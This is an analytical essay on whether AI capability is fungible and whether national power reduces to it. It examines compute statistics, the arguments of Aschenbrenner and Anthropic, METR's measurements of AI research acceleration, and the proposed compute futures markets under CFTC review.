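# Whether AI capability is fungible and whether national power reduces to it

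## What is being claimed when AI capability is called fungible or equated with national power?

Many strategists treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a general resource that a country can turn into wealth, weapons, science or influence as it chooses. They conclude that the country with the most AI will be the most powerful. This view combines fungibility, a term from economics, with national power, a term from the study of international politics. Both terms have more than one meaning, so someone can accept the view under one set of meanings and reject it under another.

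Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026) puts China's AI computing capacity at 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146% from a year earlier. (One EFLOPS is a quintillion, or $10^{18}$, arithmetic operations per second.) What can China do now that it could not do in September 2025?

With about two and a half times the computing capacity, China can run more AI. People's Daily's *China advances coordinated development of intelligent computing, advanced storage capacity* (2026) lists everyday uses such as estimating the calories in a meal from a photograph, managing city traffic, scheduling factory work, and generating images for the media. China can do up to two and a half times as much of this with the same software, or it can use the new capacity to build better software, which may give it abilities it never had. Some of the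 capacity may also sit idle. Computing facilities of all kinds across China had a rack utilization rate of 71.4% in mid-2026, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026), a report on an industry ministry briefing.

A country can double its AI capacity without gaining on its rivals if theirs grows just as fast, so its share of the total also matters. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Even then, predicting from EFLOPS whether a neighbour will give way in a border dispute takes several more assumptions.

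### Compute, capability and fungibility

Compute is the processing power of the chips that train and run AI models. The think tank IAPS says in *Compute is a Strategic Resource* that developers want it to train new models, run research experiments, generate artificial training data, refine existing models, and serve a growing number of users. Chinese planners expect serving users, which engineers call inference, to use most of the country's AI computing. Xinhua quotes a conference organizer who expects inference to reach 85% of it by 2030.

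AI capability is the difficulty and range of the tasks that the AI systems available to an actor can do, and the amount of work they can do at once. Using extra chips to run an existing model raises only the amount of work. To raise the difficulty or range, a developer has to use the chips to make a better model. Scaling laws are the reason to expect this to work. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes them as the idea that performance improves at predictable rates as models, datasets and computing power grow. The improvement can be predictable without being proportional, so doubling the compute need not make a model twice as good in any useful sense.

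National totals also combine machines that serve different people. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that a national supercomputer is not equivalent to a private training cluster, because each gives a different kind of access. Owning chips is also different from using them, since most developers of the most advanced models use chips that belong to someone else, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

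A thing is fungible if its units can replace one another, or if it can serve any of many uses without much loss. *Power analysis* (Guzzini 2010), a set of encyclopedia entries on power in international relations, describes a fungible good as one that can stand in for another of the same class and that keeps its value outside any specific context. Money has both properties, which is why it is the usual example, but most things have at most one. Dialysis filters of the same model are interchangeable but have no other use. An experienced civil servant can run a port or a census, but may be impossible to replace.

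Military writers tend to use "fungible" to mean that a capability has many uses. In a War on the Rocks article about NATO, a capability is fungible if forces can put it on several platforms and use it for several missions. According to the article, such systems may cost more to buy but be cheaper for the range of missions they can accomplish.

A commodity is a good so standardized that buyers do not care which supplier's unit they receive, so it meets one half of the definition of fungibility, that units are replaceable. People sometimes use the word to make a claim about scarcity or control instead. IAPS describes opponents who see compute as an abundant global commodity that governments cannot usefully control, and responds that compute is a strategic resource like oil. But oil is also a commodity, at least within a grade. The two sides disagree about whether compute is scarce and whether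 governments can control it, and showing that compute is standardized would not resolve either question.

### Three meanings of national power

National power is a state's ability to bring about the outcomes it wants, including when others resist. Observers cannot see this ability directly, so they have relied on three kinds of proxies. *Three approaches to the measurement of power in international relations* (Hart, 1976) distinguishes control over resources, control over actors, and control over events and outcomes.

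Suppose a state builds an AI system that can find and patch flaws in electricity grids. The system is a power resource, an asset from which the state may gain influence. If the state offers the system to a neighbour in return for its vote for a fisheries treaty, and the neighbour changes its vote as a result, the state has exercised influence. If the treaty then passes, the state also gets the outcome it wanted. But if the neighbour already intended to vote for the treaty, the state gets that outcome without exercising influence. The state can also change the neighbour's vote and still not get the outcome, if a third country blocks the treaty.

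Scholars have long disagreed about which of these to call "power." Hart preferred to measure control over events and outcomes. Tellis (2015), in *Assessing National Power in Asia*, starts from resources, because analysts can count and compare them, and adds the ability to turn them into something usable. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, warns against confusing power with either the assets behind it or its successful use. Kitchen compares assets to a bottle of whiskey, which can make somebody drunk, but only once somebody drinks it, and how drunk depends on the drinker and the company. Successful use is also a poor test, since the United States failed to get what it wanted in Vietnam, yet few people conclude that it was the weaker country in the 1960s.

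"AI makes a country powerful" could be a claim about assets, about the behaviour of other governments, or about results. The claim about assets is the easiest to defend because useful AI is an asset, so the claim is nearly true by definition. A headline about who will dominate the century is a claim about other governments' behaviour and about results.

### Four claims about AI

People who call AI fungible may have any of four things in mind:

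1. One supplier's AI can replace another's.
2. AI that is good at one task is good at others.
3. AI can replace other inputs, such as labour, factories or time.
4. The resulting power works for any purpose.

Whether one supplier's AI model can replace another's is a question about markets and access. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to block foreign nationals from two of its models, and the order lasted 18 days (*America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence*, Chicago Policy Review, 2026). A foreign firm lost little if it could switch to another supplier's model, but it had to go without anything that only those two models could do.

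The Modern War Institute at West Point repeats the phrase "a nation of geniuses in a data center", which describes AI able to do whatever a human can do with a laptop and an internet connection. The idea behind the phrase is that capability transfers between tasks, so the AI's owner need not decide in advance whether to have chemists or tax lawyers. This capability does not include physical work such as welding a hull.

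A stronger claim is that AI can replace other inputs. IAPS suggests that compute may become directly convertible into many forms of cognitive labour as companies build more reliable AI agents. If so, a country could use chips to make up for a shortage of engineers. It is harder to argue that chips could make up for a shortage of shipyards, and harder still for a shortage of time, because some experiments and some construction can't be sped up.

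The claim that power works for any purpose is about power in general, and it would be just as contentious if the power came from oil or aircraft carriers. Guzzini traces it to an analogy with money. On this analogy, states can use power in any field as buyers can spend cash in any shop, so analysts can measure all of a state's assets on one scale. The political scientist David Baldwin rejected the analogy, arguing that power is always relational, an effect on particular people in particular matters.

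### What the reduction claim depends on

The reduction claim is that a state's AI capability fixes, or nearly fixes, its power. A little notation shows which of the four claims it depends on. Let $A$ be a state's AI capability, $X$ everything else that bears on its power (workers, factories, energy, allies, geography), and $P$ its power. Almost anyone would accept that

$$P = F(A, X),$$

which only means that AI matters along with other things. The reduction claim is that $X$ drops out, leaving

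$$P \approx f(A).$$

This makes sense only if $A$ is a single quantity, which requires skill to transfer between tasks. If skill at chemistry implied nothing about skill at logistics, $A$ would be a list of scores. Two countries could each lead on half of it, and "the country with the most AI" would not clearly refer to either. $X$ drops out only if AI replaces the other inputs or acquires them quickly enough that a shortage never lasts. $P$ is a single quantity only if power carries over from one field to another. Otherwise a state could be strong in trade and weak at sea, with no overall level of power for AI to determine.

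Whether one supplier's AI can replace another's affects how a country gets its $A$, but it is not a term in the formula. If every supplier's AI were equally good, a country could buy its capability abroad, and a national lead in building models would be worth less. Power could still follow from whatever capability each country had, as it could if no supplier's AI could replace another's. Whether AI models are becoming a commodity is therefore not evidence for or against the reduction claim, though it does bear on whether a government should pay for models of its own.

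A weaker version of the reduction claim does not require AI capability or national power to be a single quantity. It says that AI capability in a given field determines power in that field, so that AI cyber capability, for example, determines power in cyberspace. That would still be a striking result, but it would not give an overall ranking of nations.

### Correlation, necessity, sufficiency

Statements that AI and power go together come in at least three strengths, and writers slide between them.

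The weakest claim is that countries with more AI tend to be more powerful. Morgan Stanley analysts made a proposal of this kind when they suggested that investors might assess a country's "Gross Domestic Intelligence", its stock of AI resources and above all of compute. According to The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI*, they offered it as an extra layer in judging how competitive nations and industries are. One exception would not refute this correlation, but the correlation would not show that AI makes countries powerful, since rich countries can afford both data centres and navies.

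A different claim is that advanced AI is necessary for a state to be a leading power. A single leading power with little AI would refute it. Tellis makes a claim of this form about material power in general, calling it "necessary, though not sufficient" for a country to achieve its strategic objectives. *National Power After AI*, from the Georgetown research centre CSET, also leans toward the necessity claim. It criticizes analysts who picture AI making aircraft, businesses and nations about 10% faster and stronger, and instead compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which made industrial capacity central to national power. But it predicts that a state's existing population, resources and institutions will affect how much the state gains from AI, so $X$ stays in the formula.

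Sufficiency means that enough AI makes a state powerful whatever else it lacks. A single weak state with abundant AI would disprove it. Few people assert this outright, but it turns up as a modelling assumption. To keep their qualitative causal model compact, Clancy and Naugle (2026) assume in *AI Sovereignty* that a nation's total zettaFLOPS (thousands of EFLOPS) determine its national power. They do not present this as a finding. Their diagrams also show something narrower than national power as a whole, "national power in agentic AI", meaning AI that pursues complex goals autonomously. Their proposed measures of it count advanced models as well as compute.

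The reduction claim implies that AI capability is sufficient for national power and, read strictly, that it is also necessary. If national power is approximately a function of AI capability, $P \approx f(A)$, and more AI always means more power, then a state with less AI cannot match a rival's power by other means, such as a nuclear arsenal or control of a strait.

All three versions of the claim also need a stated time period, because a claim that is false of the systems of 2026 could be true of a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in every field. According to Segal, AI's effect on geopolitics depends on the technology's trajectory.

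### From compute to outcomes

Turning a data centre into a diplomatic success takes five steps, called conversions, and each can lose value. Compute must become model capability, capability must become useful work, work must add to economic or military resources, resources must produce influence, and influence must produce the outcome the state wanted.

A state might use its new chips to train a model that schedules production better than any before it. To use the model, a shipyard has to reorganize shifts and trust the schedule. It can then launch more patrol ships, if it has the steel and the welders. A neighbour that used to contest a fishing ground may now stay away, or it may decide that the ground is worth a confrontation. If it stays away, the state's fishermen get their catch, provided the fish are still there. Whether capability transfers between tasks matters most when the shipyard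 puts the model to work, and whether it can replace other inputs matters most when that work is turned into ships. Whether power works for any purpose matters when the state tries to use the same ships to win a concession on tariffs. A state that rents a foreign model skips the training but depends on its supplier from then on.

Small losses at each stage compound. Suppose each stage can be measured, and a 1% rise at one stage brings a 0.7% rise at the next. After five steps, doubling compute raises the final stage by about 12%, since $2^{0.7^5} \approx 1.12$. With 0.9 in place of 0.7, the gain is about 51%. These figures are invented, and the real steps may not be smooth. A paper on international security by the AI company OpenAI lists "capability thresholds that flip deterrence dynamics" among the features of AI most likely to matter. At such a threshold, a small gain in capability could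 produce a very large change in influence.

The chain also runs in reverse, since wealth buys chips and influence can secure their supply. Clancy and Naugle draw the early part of the chain as a set of loops in which growth creates scarcities of accelerators (AI chips), electricity, water, data and skilled workers. A country strong in chips can grow for a while and then stall because it lacks the electricity or water to run them. Such loops make it hard to infer causes from a correlation between AI capability and national power, since powerful states may have more AI because they were powerful first.

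Analysts of power distinguished a country's resources from its ability to use them well before the current AI boom. The framework that Tellis adopted from the research organization RAND puts budgets, manpower and the defence industry under "strategic resources" and lists "conversion capability" separately, beginning with threats and strategy. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) similarly criticizes national AI strategies for citing domestic models and public computing infrastructure as evidence of sovereignty, because an inventory of assets does not show what a country can do with them.

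Failed conversion can also be used to excuse a wrong estimate of a country's power. After the American defeat in Vietnam, Guzzini recalls, some scholars held that the United States had the necessary power but lacked the will to use it. If that explanation is always available, no defeat can count against an estimate of a country's power. Someone who believes that AI determines national power could say the same of any AI-rich state that fails to get its way. The claim that national power reduces to AI capability can be tested only if it specifies in advance how much AI should produce which results, over whom and by when.

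## What is the strongest case that AI capability will decide national power?

The people who come closest to claiming that national power reduces to AI capability give a timeframe for it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of the case in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects that once one country has superintelligence, militaries without it will be hopelessly outclassed within years. *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026 by the American AI company Anthropic, describes two ways the competition between the United States and China could stand two years later.

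Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. Compute buys capability.
2. A capable model is labour that its owner can copy.
3. This labour speeds up AI research itself.
4. A lead in AI spreads to science, industry and weapons.
5. Rivals cannot catch up in time.

If all five claims are true, a modest advantage in chips could become an overwhelming advantage in power within a few years, because the advantage grows at each step. The evidence is much better for the first three claims than for the last two.

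### From chips to virtual employees

Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient in developing AI, and argues that talent, data and better algorithms are each "irrelevant if the compute is insufficient". It also argues that the country with more compute will tend to get better algorithms, because researchers discover them by running experiments, which themselves require chips.

By this measure the United States is far ahead. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product roadmaps, which projects that the Chinese chipmaker will produce 4% as much total processing performance as the American one in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its export controls, a policy Anthropic was lobbying for. Epoch AI's estimate of where new computing power has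 gone since 2022 implies a ratio closer to seven. The Huawei figures also cover only one company's output, and Anthropic says Chinese developers smuggle in American chips and rent them in Southeast Asia.

Aschenbrenner was less sure in 2024 that chips would be decisive. *Situational Awareness* attributes at least half of AI progress to algorithms, and predicts that the binding constraint on the largest training clusters will be construction, above all building the 100 gigawatts of power capacity that a trillion-dollar cluster needs. China had built roughly as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. Aschenbrenner also thought that the chips China could already make were good enough, but he didn't know how many it could make. If the Huawei projections are right, China can't make many of them two years later.

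The next premise turns chips into workers. A common comparison treats each running copy of an AI model as a virtual employee. A country needs a couple of decades to raise and train one chemist, and then it has one chemist. A developer pays once to train a model, and can afterwards start another copy wherever it has chips free. The size of the virtual workforce is then roughly

$$N = \frac{C}{c},$$

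where $C$ is the compute available for running models and $c$ is the compute that one copy uses. If two countries have equally good models and one has 11 times the compute, it can field a million virtual employees against the other's 91,000. Population has always limited how many engineers a state could have, and on this picture the limit moves to chips and the electricity to run them.

Aschenbrenner describes billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the smartest human. Anthropic describes a "country of geniuses in a data center", which it thinks may be close. The formula makes both scenarios look stronger because it counts only the number of copies. Ten people in a team do not get ten times as much done as one person, and ten copies of a model may not either. The compute per copy also isn't fixed. A developer can often get better answers by letting a model work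 longer on a problem, but this leaves fewer chips for other copies.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A government could put its virtual employees to work on tax law or tank design. The argument becomes much stronger if some of them work on AI, because then the workforce improves itself.

The best-known measure of whether models can do this sort of work is the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explains it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. If $t$ is the time a task takes a human, the model's chance of success is

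$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon is $h$, the length of task at which the model has a 50% chance.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, not how long the model works. AI agents are usually several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon also can't do every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human in the comparison is a skilled newcomer to the project, such as a freelance contractor, who would be slower than someone who already knew it.

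Time horizons have grown exponentially, and faster in recent years. In January, METR (2026) estimated that they had doubled about every 197 days over its whole series of models, but about every 131 days since 2023. By May, the best models were becoming too capable for the test, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the test with tasks that take humans far longer, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found some capabilities still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

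The trend is more certain than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doublings can also represent different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

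A bigger worry is that METR's tasks are unusually tidy. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that AI does far worse on real research inside the companies that build it. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's chart give horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google did. Newsroom America reports a similar result from METR's November tests, in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful.

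A model that can't choose a good research question may still save researchers a lot of time, so a more direct test is whether a company that uses AI heavily is making faster progress. METR sent staff into Anthropic for 11 weeks to study this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far for the acceleration premise. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

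The doubling is an estimate based on benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, reports that scores on an index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the results from public models alone could also fit a one-off jump with no lasting change of pace, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

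Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the researchers' output. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Treat capability as training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The growth rates of the two then add up:

$$g_{\text{capability}} = g_{\text{compute}} + g_{\text{algorithms}}.$$

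If compute and algorithms used to contribute equally to AI progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Improving algorithms takes both labour and chips for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so two to three times the progress takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra rounds this up to perhaps ten times, because researchers use up the easy ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI speeds up their work about twelvefold.

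By the same arithmetic, even an extraordinary tenfold gain in research labour at a single company would only double progress in software research. Software research also suits AI better than most things a state might want done.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) drew the boldest conclusions from METR's assessment. They belong to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. They calculate that AI now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave this less than a 4% chance. Unless developers deliberately slow down, they now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task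 before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

METR's finding was the largest single influence on their forecast, so the forecast isn't independent confirmation of it. They have also both overestimated and underestimated the pace of progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace the scenario had predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%. The model they used in August 2026 then turned out to be too slow.

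Even a superhuman AI researcher might not set off a runaway acceleration. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson separates the prediction that AI will soon automate AI research from the prediction that progress will then keep accelerating without more chips. He thinks METR's findings strongly support the first and moderately support the second. Labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without a compute shortage, which rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still slow progress later.

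### From a lead in AI to a lead in everything else

Everything described so far could happen inside a few office buildings in San Francisco. Better AI will change the balance of power only if it produces better science, factories and weapons.

Anthropic expects AI capability to decide national power. It predicts that advanced AI will speed up research and development in semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials, so that a lead in AI widens into a lead across the technologies that matter for national security. It thinks a government could deploy some new military capabilities, such as better coordination of drone swarms, in "weeks, not years". Its best evidence comes from cybersecurity. With access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in the whole of 2025. If a hostile government had had the model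 first, it could have used it to find and exploit the same sort of flaws. But a company can ship a software fix as soon as someone has checked it, so the Firefox result is weaker evidence about fields such as advanced materials, where a new alloy still has to be made in a furnace.

Aschenbrenner holds the premise more strongly than Anthropic does. He argues that automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, and that robots could then build factories that make more robots, which might raise economic growth to tens of percent a year. He compares the resulting military advantage to the American-led coalition's over Iraq in the Gulf War, and thinks it could overcome even a nuclear deterrent. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much frictions will slow progress, but argues that the leader would only need technology a few decades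 better than its opponent's. That requires less invention, but the leader would still have to manufacture the weapons, and his answer to a shortage of factories or workers depends on solving robotics.

The Trump administration adopted a broader version of the premise in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which opens with the prediction that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will decide the standards the rest of the world uses and gain both economically and militarily. An ecosystem includes customers, suppliers and foreign users as well as models, so the administration made exporting American AI technology a priority.

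Anthropic also counts more than models. Its paper divides the competition into four fronts:

- **Intelligence:** which countries develop the most capable models.
- **Domestic adoption:** which countries integrate AI most effectively across their commercial and public sectors.
- **Global distribution:** which countries deploy the AI systems and hardware on which the world economy runs.
- **Resilience:** which countries stay politically stable through the economic transition.

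Anthropic ranks intelligence first because it expects the capabilities of the best models to drive the most consequential geopolitical changes, and because better models also help to win users at home and abroad. But it says intelligence alone is not enough. If China put slightly weaker models to use faster and sold cheap, subsidized AI to the rest of the world, it could gain advantages that outweigh its deficit in intelligence. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread through economies, has written a reply to the paper.

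### Whether rivals can catch up

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both think the United States could secure a lasting lead if it took their advice, but neither predicts outright that rivals will fail to catch up.

Anthropic estimates that the best American models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. It thinks the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by cutting off China's access to smuggled and rented chips and by stopping Chinese developers from training their models on the outputs of American ones. In its favourable scenario for 2028, China does not match the newest American models of that year until 2029 or 2030. In the unfavourable one, China stays a few months behind and wins on adoption and price. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that these measures would hold back, so it has a commercial as well as a political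 interest in recommending them.

Theft could end a lead much faster than distillation does. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought security at American AI companies was so weak that China could easily steal their key algorithms, or even a finished automated researcher, and start its own acceleration with less caution. Lifland and colleagues still think China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe the model itself. So the people who expect the fastest acceleration also doubt that its benefits will stay in one country.

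Acceleration does make any given lead worth more. Suppose that two countries develop along the same path, with one $\tau$ months behind, and that the leader's capability grows at a rate $r$. The gap between them is then about

$$\Delta A \approx r\,\tau.$$

If $r$ doubles, a six-month lead contains as much progress as a one-year lead used to, but the follower will still have today's leading models in six months. Whether that is too late depends on how fast the leader can turn better models into a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years would usually be enough. In a very rapid acceleration, he thinks a few months might be enough, because superhuman hacking could disable a rival's military before anyone had built a new weapon. A lead of a few months looks short for anything that requires factories.

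The acceleration premise also weakens the chips premise a little. The more progress virtual researchers can make with a fixed stock of chips, the less a chip shortage holds back a rival that has stolen a good model. The country with more chips would still have more virtual researchers and keep some advantage, but the rival's smaller stock might be enough to reach a dangerous level of capability soon afterwards.

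### Which premises carry the reduction claim

Under the reduction claim, a state's power depends almost entirely on its AI capability. The premises about compute, copied labour and faster research mostly explain where that capability comes from and how quickly it can grow. They could all be true even if the reduction claim is false. A country might have the best models in the world and millions of virtual employees, and still lose a dispute over a strait because it had too few ships. Copied labour does replace one other source of power, the workforce for jobs that need only a computer, but it doesn't change a country's energy, factories, geography or allies.

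To remove $X$, the argument needs the premise that a lead in AI spreads. For national power to reduce to AI capability, AI must supply whatever a state lacks, and soon enough that the shortage doesn't matter. Aschenbrenner's self-building robot factories would do this, but shorter research cycles wouldn't. Better science, industry and weapons aren't enough, because a state with more factories may gain more from the same AI.

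The argument also depends on the premise that rivals cannot catch up. If every major power reached about the same capability within a few months, AI could transform all of them and still explain little about which was strongest. With $A$ nearly equal everywhere, differences in power would have to come from $X$.

Anthropic's position therefore stops short of the reduction claim. Since it thinks better models help a country to win adoption and foreign users, it in effect holds that

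$$P = F(A, X), \quad \text{where } X \text{ depends partly on } A.$$

On this view, a lead in models adds to national power both directly and through its effect on the other fronts. But those fronts depend only partly on models. In Anthropic's unfavourable scenario, the balance of power shifts toward China while China's models are still slightly worse than America's.

Aschenbrenner comes closer, but even his argument is mostly about military power. To extend it to national power in general, he must also assume that power works for any purpose, which is not one of the five premises. He can leave this assumption largely undefended because he imagines an advantage so complete that no rival could resist. The assumption is far less obvious for two countries with similar armies whose best models are six months apart.

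## Can AI capability be traded like a commodity?

A country that cannot build good AI models might still buy access to them, as countries without oil wells buy oil. How safely it can do this depends partly on whether one supplier's product can replace another's, and that depends on what the country is buying. It can rent chips by the hour and run its own software. It can pay to use someone else's model, which sellers meter in tokens (words or parts of words that the model reads and produces). Or it can pay for finished work, such as a translated manual or a repaired computer program.

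Wheat comes in standard grades, keeps in a silo, travels cheaply, and tastes the same whoever grew it. AI products meet these tests unevenly:

| Test | Chip-hours | Tokens | Finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard grades | Fairly good within one type of chip | Only within one model | Rare, since most jobs are made to order |
| Storage | None | Almost none | Easy |
| Transport | Chips stay put, but users can connect from far away | Over the internet | Over the internet |
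| Indifference between suppliers | Partial | Weak | Strong only where checking is cheap |

An hour on an Nvidia H100, a widely rented AI chip, is much the same in Texas as in Norway. But training a large model takes thousands of chips with fast links between them, and the same number of chips scattered across many buildings is a poor substitute. Unused chip time also can't be stored for later.

A token is a unit of quantity, like a litre, which can measure petrol or milk. A million tokens from a model that can find a flaw in a program are worth more than a million from a model that can't. Sellers also can't stockpile tokens, because they don't know in advance what customers will ask.

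Finished work can be stored, and it sometimes comes closest to making suppliers interchangeable. A mathematician doesn't need to care which model wrote a proof if a computer has checked it. A legal opinion can't be checked so easily, so a minister who receives one has to rely on the supplier's reputation.

### Compute futures

So far, financial exchanges have concentrated on chip-hours. Futures contracts let businesses protect themselves against price changes by agreeing today on a price for a later date. On May 12, 2026, the American exchange company CME Group and the data firm Silicon Data announced a plan for futures on computing power, according to Bloomberg's *CME to Create Futures Market for Computing Power Backing AI* (2026). Two competing plans followed within the month, one from the exchange company ICE and its partner Ornn, and one from Architect Financial Technologies. The law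 firm Willkie's briefing *Great Question, Let's Break It Down* (2026) cites both.

CME planned one contract for the H100 and another for the B200, a newer and faster Nvidia chip. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets the size of each at 730 GPU-hours, or one chip running for an average month. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of chip that runs most AI.) Traders could buy or sell up to 36 months ahead. Nobody would receive a chip, or an hour's use of one. CME would settle the contracts in cash against Silicon Data's index of hourly rents, so a buyer who had agreed on a price $K$ would receive

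$$730 \times (I - K)$$

dollars per contract if the index stood at $I$ at the end, and would pay if the result was negative.

In a hypothetical example, a developer renting 100 H100s buys 100 contracts at $2.50 an hour to protect itself against a rise in rent. If the index ends at $3.00, the developer receives $36,500, which exactly covers a 50-cent rise in its own rent. But if its provider has raised the rent by 80 cents, the developer is $21,900 short. The contract protects the developer only as far as H100 rents move together, so its usefulness depends on how much of a commodity H100-hours already are.

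According to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*, the indexes follow on-demand rents at "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI chips, and leave out giants such as Amazon and Microsoft. A developer that rents from one of the giants, or on a long contract, may see its rent move quite differently from the index.

The lack of storage also matters. With oil, the futures price can't rise far above today's price $p_0$ plus the cost $k$ of financing and storing the oil until delivery:

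$$K \le p_0 + k.$$

If the futures price of oil rose above today's price plus the cost of holding oil until delivery, traders would buy oil now, store it, and sell it forward at a certain profit until the gap closed. Chip-hours can't be stored, so today's rent sets no ceiling on their futures price, which depends on what traders expect of future supply and demand. This makes chip-hour futures harder to price, but a market is still possible, since people trade electricity futures, which have the same problem.

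### The regulator's doubts and the missed launch

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, calls compute a "scarce, capital-intensive commodity" in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (August 21, 2026). The CFTC also says that compute "may not yet exhibit" some usual features of commodities with futures markets, including fungibility, standardization and enough trading. The two statements are compatible because American futures law uses "commodity" very broadly. Exchanges already list futures on interest rates and the weather.

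The CFTC has doubts because prices differ widely between providers, regions and types of contract, and most spending is through private deals at undisclosed prices. The industry also hasn't agreed on what the underlying "compute" should be. The CFTC therefore asked how far units from different producers can replace each other without adjustment, and what adjustments for quality or grade would be needed if they can't. It called its views preliminary and proposed no rules.

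It was at least as worried about manipulation. Some published price indexes rely partly on the rates cloud providers post, and a provider can change its posted rate whenever it likes. A provider that also held futures could profit by moving the index. Uniform chips would not solve this if a few companies still controlled the prices that go into the index.

Supporters of the contracts can reply that trading creates standards. The CFTC quotes a US Supreme Court account of the nineteenth-century grain exchanges, in which traders wrote their own rules on quantity, quality and delivery until only price was left to negotiate. CME seems to expect something similar for compute. The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October* quotes a CME executive as saying that the contracts "turn compute into a standardised, tradable commodity". Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW,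 has predicted that compute will become the world's largest commodity, according to Markets Media's *Compute Becomes Currency of the AI Age* (2026). DRW backs Silicon Data, so Wilson has a financial interest in the prediction.

Grain is a good precedent, but AI chips go out of date in a way that grades of wheat don't. A contract that ends in three years may refer to a chip that few developers will still want by then, so exchanges would have to keep introducing new grades and persuading traders to move to them.

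CME had planned to start trading on October 5. But in August the CFTC stopped exchanges from listing any compute derivatives until its comment period ended, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds eye compute futures as brokers prepare for AI derivatives market*. Comments were due on October 20. *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reported that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, objected to the long review when the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product. Kalshi has since withdrawn its contracts.

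The CFTC then extended its review of CME's two contracts to November 9, citing "novel or complex issues" and the consultation (EconoTimes, *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures*, 2026). The consultation drew more than 100 responses (Srinivasan, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*, 2026). On November 18, exchanges including Nodal and Architect were still seeking approval (Srinivasan, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*, 2026). CME does not appear to have announced an approval or a new launch date by early December.

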